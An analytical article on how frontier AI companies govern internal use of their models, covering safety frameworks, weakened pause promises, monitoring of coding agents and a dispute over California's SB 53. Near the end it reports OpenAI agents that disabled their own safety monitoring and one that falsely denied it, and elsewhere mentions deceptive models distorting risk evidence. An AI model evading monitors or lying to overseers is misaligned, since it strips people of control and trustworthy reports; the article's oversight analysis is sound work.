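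Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, sees this as progress. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he recalled that companies at first had little or no interest in the survey and said of the latest turnout, "It shows that they care." But the number of participants stayed at five over the last two editions, while the number of companies rose from eight to nine. Google DeepMind took part in 2026 but did not answer the questions on internal deployment.

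Some companies also told the Future of Life Institute how far they had implemented their safety frameworks, which is relevant to internal use. OpenAI said it was still implementing its framework, a year after publishing the current version. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs. The survey asked which parts were missing, but neither company's published answer lists any. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented everything its framework required for the risks it had detected.

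OpenAI also said it had no written policy of telling any outside body when tests show that a model exceeds the company's limit for acceptable risk. The question covered models that the company will never release, so no written policy would require OpenAI to warn a government about a dangerous model that only its staff use.

### Replies in public

Mistral, which came last in the 2026 Index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can add their own safety controls and outsiders can examine the models. It argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk.

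Mistral has a point about released models, and the Future of Life Institute partly accepts it. Its evidence sheet lists Mistral's open weights as "de facto deep access" under support for outside research. But Mistral's reply did not mention internal use, and openness does little to address it, because outsiders can examine the weights only after Mistral publishes them. By then, its staff may have used the model for weeks.

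In February 2026, OpenAI publicly defended its handling of a promise about internal use. It was replying to the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, not to a scorecard.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The dispute began when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating triggers the clause on misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

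The allegation had legal weight because California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and it bans misleading statements about compliance.

OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

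The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group whose president is one of the Index's reviewers, said the wording did not look ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This does not settle whether the model can work autonomously, because a model can work for a long time while a person steers it.

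The Midas Project's reading seems closer to the text. The passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes from the framework ties the safeguards to the cybersecurity rating and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, since a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to escape or sabotage research. But OpenAI should have added the autonomy condition to the framework before the model met the threshold, and it explained its reading only in the safety report it published with the model.

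OpenAI had still not rewritten the clause by June 2026, when the institute listed the framework as last updated in April 2025. California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether the state was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that it follow the plan and describe it honestly.

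### What the new policies require

The table compares the four companies' policies and practices on internal use. It describes Anthropic's policy as of April 2026, the version in the Index.

| | Commitment or practice | Conditions | What the company weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitors internal coding agents, but has not promised to continue | Safeguards against misalignment apply at "High" cyber ability | An earlier limit on the risk level of models it could deploy |
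| Google DeepMind | Reviews risk before high-risk internal deployment | Applies only at set levels of ability | A promise to put development on hold |
| Anthropic | Shares unredacted risk reports with many employees | Full logging starts at a threshold for automated research | A promise to pause whatever competitors do |
| Meta | Regularly assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | Sends summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | A "Stop" rule at its highest risk level |

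### OpenAI

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the AI monitor on its internal coding agents reads their written reasoning as well as their actions. The monitor alerts the company to actions that may conflict with a user's intentions or break internal rules. It covers all "standard" internal uses of coding agents, so its value depends partly on how much work OpenAI treats as non-standard.

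OpenAI has also withdrawn a model from its own staff. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI employees on problems with an unreleased model the company was using internally. One employee wrote that OpenAI had taken down "a well loved system" for further testing, although this slowed the company's own work. Thezvi welcomed the decision but thought it was a bad sign that such a step counted as good news.

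In this case OpenAI did more than its framework required, because the framework does not cover withdrawing a model already in use. That reflects well on the people who made the decision, but they could have decided otherwise without violating the framework.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has the most detailed rules of the four on internal deployment. It sets "critical" levels of ability, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels for less severe harm. Once a model reaches a level related to AI research or misalignment, Google DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before any high-risk internal deployment. At the critical levels, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

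One important gap in the companies' rules is that Google DeepMind promises a full assessment of a model's critical abilities before the first external deployment, but not before the first internal one. It does run lighter checks on versions of the model during development, which could reveal a problem sooner.

One of Google DeepMind's critical levels can also come too late. A model reaches this level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Staff must already have used the model by then, so the company can no longer review it before internal deployment. Google DeepMind sets earlier alert thresholds to reduce this problem, but their usefulness depends on how well the company can predict the speed-up.

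The third gap concerns staff who misuse a model. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to control insiders for now. It plans stronger measures, such as dedicated insider-risk teams, against insiders who might steal model weights, but those would not necessarily stop employees from misusing a model they are allowed to use.

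Google DeepMind's rules covered internal use before version 3.1. In September 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company required safety case reviews for large-scale internal rollouts at certain critical levels. The newer wording depends on risk instead of scale, so it could cover a small but dangerous experiment but leave out a company-wide rollout that Google DeepMind considers low-risk.

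Promises to pause became weaker over the same period. In its first framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would" pause deployment or development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that the second version said only that a response "may" include a pause, and that later versions made no such commitment. Under version 3.1, the company can still block a high-risk deployment, but it may continue developing the model.

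It is also unclear who would block it. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", and its governance section is a single paragraph. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but describes that section as "thin" and criticises the limited accountability to outsiders.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect in February. Its promise to log critical AI development work applies only once a model reaches the threshold for automating research in key areas. AI would then search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

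According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic recommends stricter controls for the whole industry but has not committed to them itself. These controls include dividing up internal access, preventing unauthorised changes to models, and enforcing usage rules on all employees, including the chief executive. They would address misuse by insiders, which logging can detect but may not prevent.

Anthropic also acknowledges that AI will do much of the research behind its risk assessments. A deceptive model could then distort the evidence the company uses to judge that model. Outside review would help, but Anthropic requires it only when a report both covers highly capable models and leaves out a significant amount of information. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

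The largest retreat is on pausing. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Since version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic has promised to delay its work only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. It argues that overall risk depends on several developers and that acting alone could be counterproductive.

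Like Anthropic's earlier clause on competitors, that argument is weak when applied to a misaligned model inside Anthropic itself. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, after the Index had finished collecting evidence.

### Meta

In April 2026, Meta replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In it, Meta recognises that loss of control may be about as likely during internal deployment as during any other kind. The company promises to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use regularly, to give authorities a summary "as appropriate", and to send faster updates if a model's relevant abilities increase at an unprecedented rate.

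Meta promises a public report with each major release, including evidence of risks that appeared during earlier internal use, but it does not promise to publish the internal-use reports themselves. The public could therefore learn about a model's problems after its release, but might learn nothing about a model that Meta never releases.

Meta has also loosened its rules for the most dangerous models. It changed the instruction at its "Critical" threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Development may continue only if Meta considers the catastrophic risks acceptable. The previous framework also limited access at this level to a small number of experts. Meta replaced this limit with a requirement for tighter control of the weights, as far as this is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". This is a significant loss for internal use, because the old rule directly limited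 which employees could use the model.

### Whether the scorecards caused the changes

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", citing the number of companies that took part. In December 2025, he gave Kulp another example of improvement, Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. Both examples concern disclosure, and neither shows that a company changed how its staff use new models. Tegmark also has an interest in showing that the Index works.

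Companies' retreat from promises to pause development is evidence against the scorecards having a strong influence on them. SaferAI gives companies credit for firm promises of this kind, and the Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening its own. If companies wrote their policies mainly to earn better grades, they would probably have kept those promises.

The law is a more convincing cause. SB 53 requires companies to publish frameworks, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It lists New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice among the relevant rules. Meta also plans to send its internal-use reports to authorities, which suggests that it had regulators in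 mind.

The timing only partly supports the idea that the law prompted companies to act. Google DeepMind had rules for large internal rollouts before SB 53 took effect, although it may have expected such laws. Companies also influenced the laws, according to GovAI, which says their voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for those in California, New York and Europe.

The companies give their own reasons:

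- OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that stronger cyber abilities make internal deployment more dangerous.
- Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains the new framework as a way for protections to keep pace with more capable models.
- Anthropic (2026) cites more than two years' experience of its policy's benefits and shortcomings.
- Google DeepMind refers to a wider discussion of safety frameworks and lists British government guidance, METR, other AI companies and an industry body.

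None of these explanations cites a scorecard as a reason. An employee may still have used a poor grade to win an argument inside a company, and outsiders would probably not hear about it. But the main evidence that scorecards have influenced how companies govern internal model use is Tegmark's statement, and it is weak evidence.

### Developments since July 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had treated ordinary instructions as authorisation, and one later gave a false denial. OpenAI thought the agents might merely have been too persistent, but could not fully explain their behaviour.

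Whatever the agents' motives were, these cases show that a monitor offers little protection if the agents it supervises can change it. Meta had already included this danger in its April framework, in a scenario where an AI system disables its monitors to avoid oversight.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model internally for research on making AI more capable. This rule is easier to follow than most of the policies above because no one has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

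A two-week wait may still be too short for outside testing. In the 2026 survey, two companies told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks. The wait also covers only one kind of internal use, although it is the kind most likely to speed up the development of more powerful models.

Outside auditors may soon see more of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.
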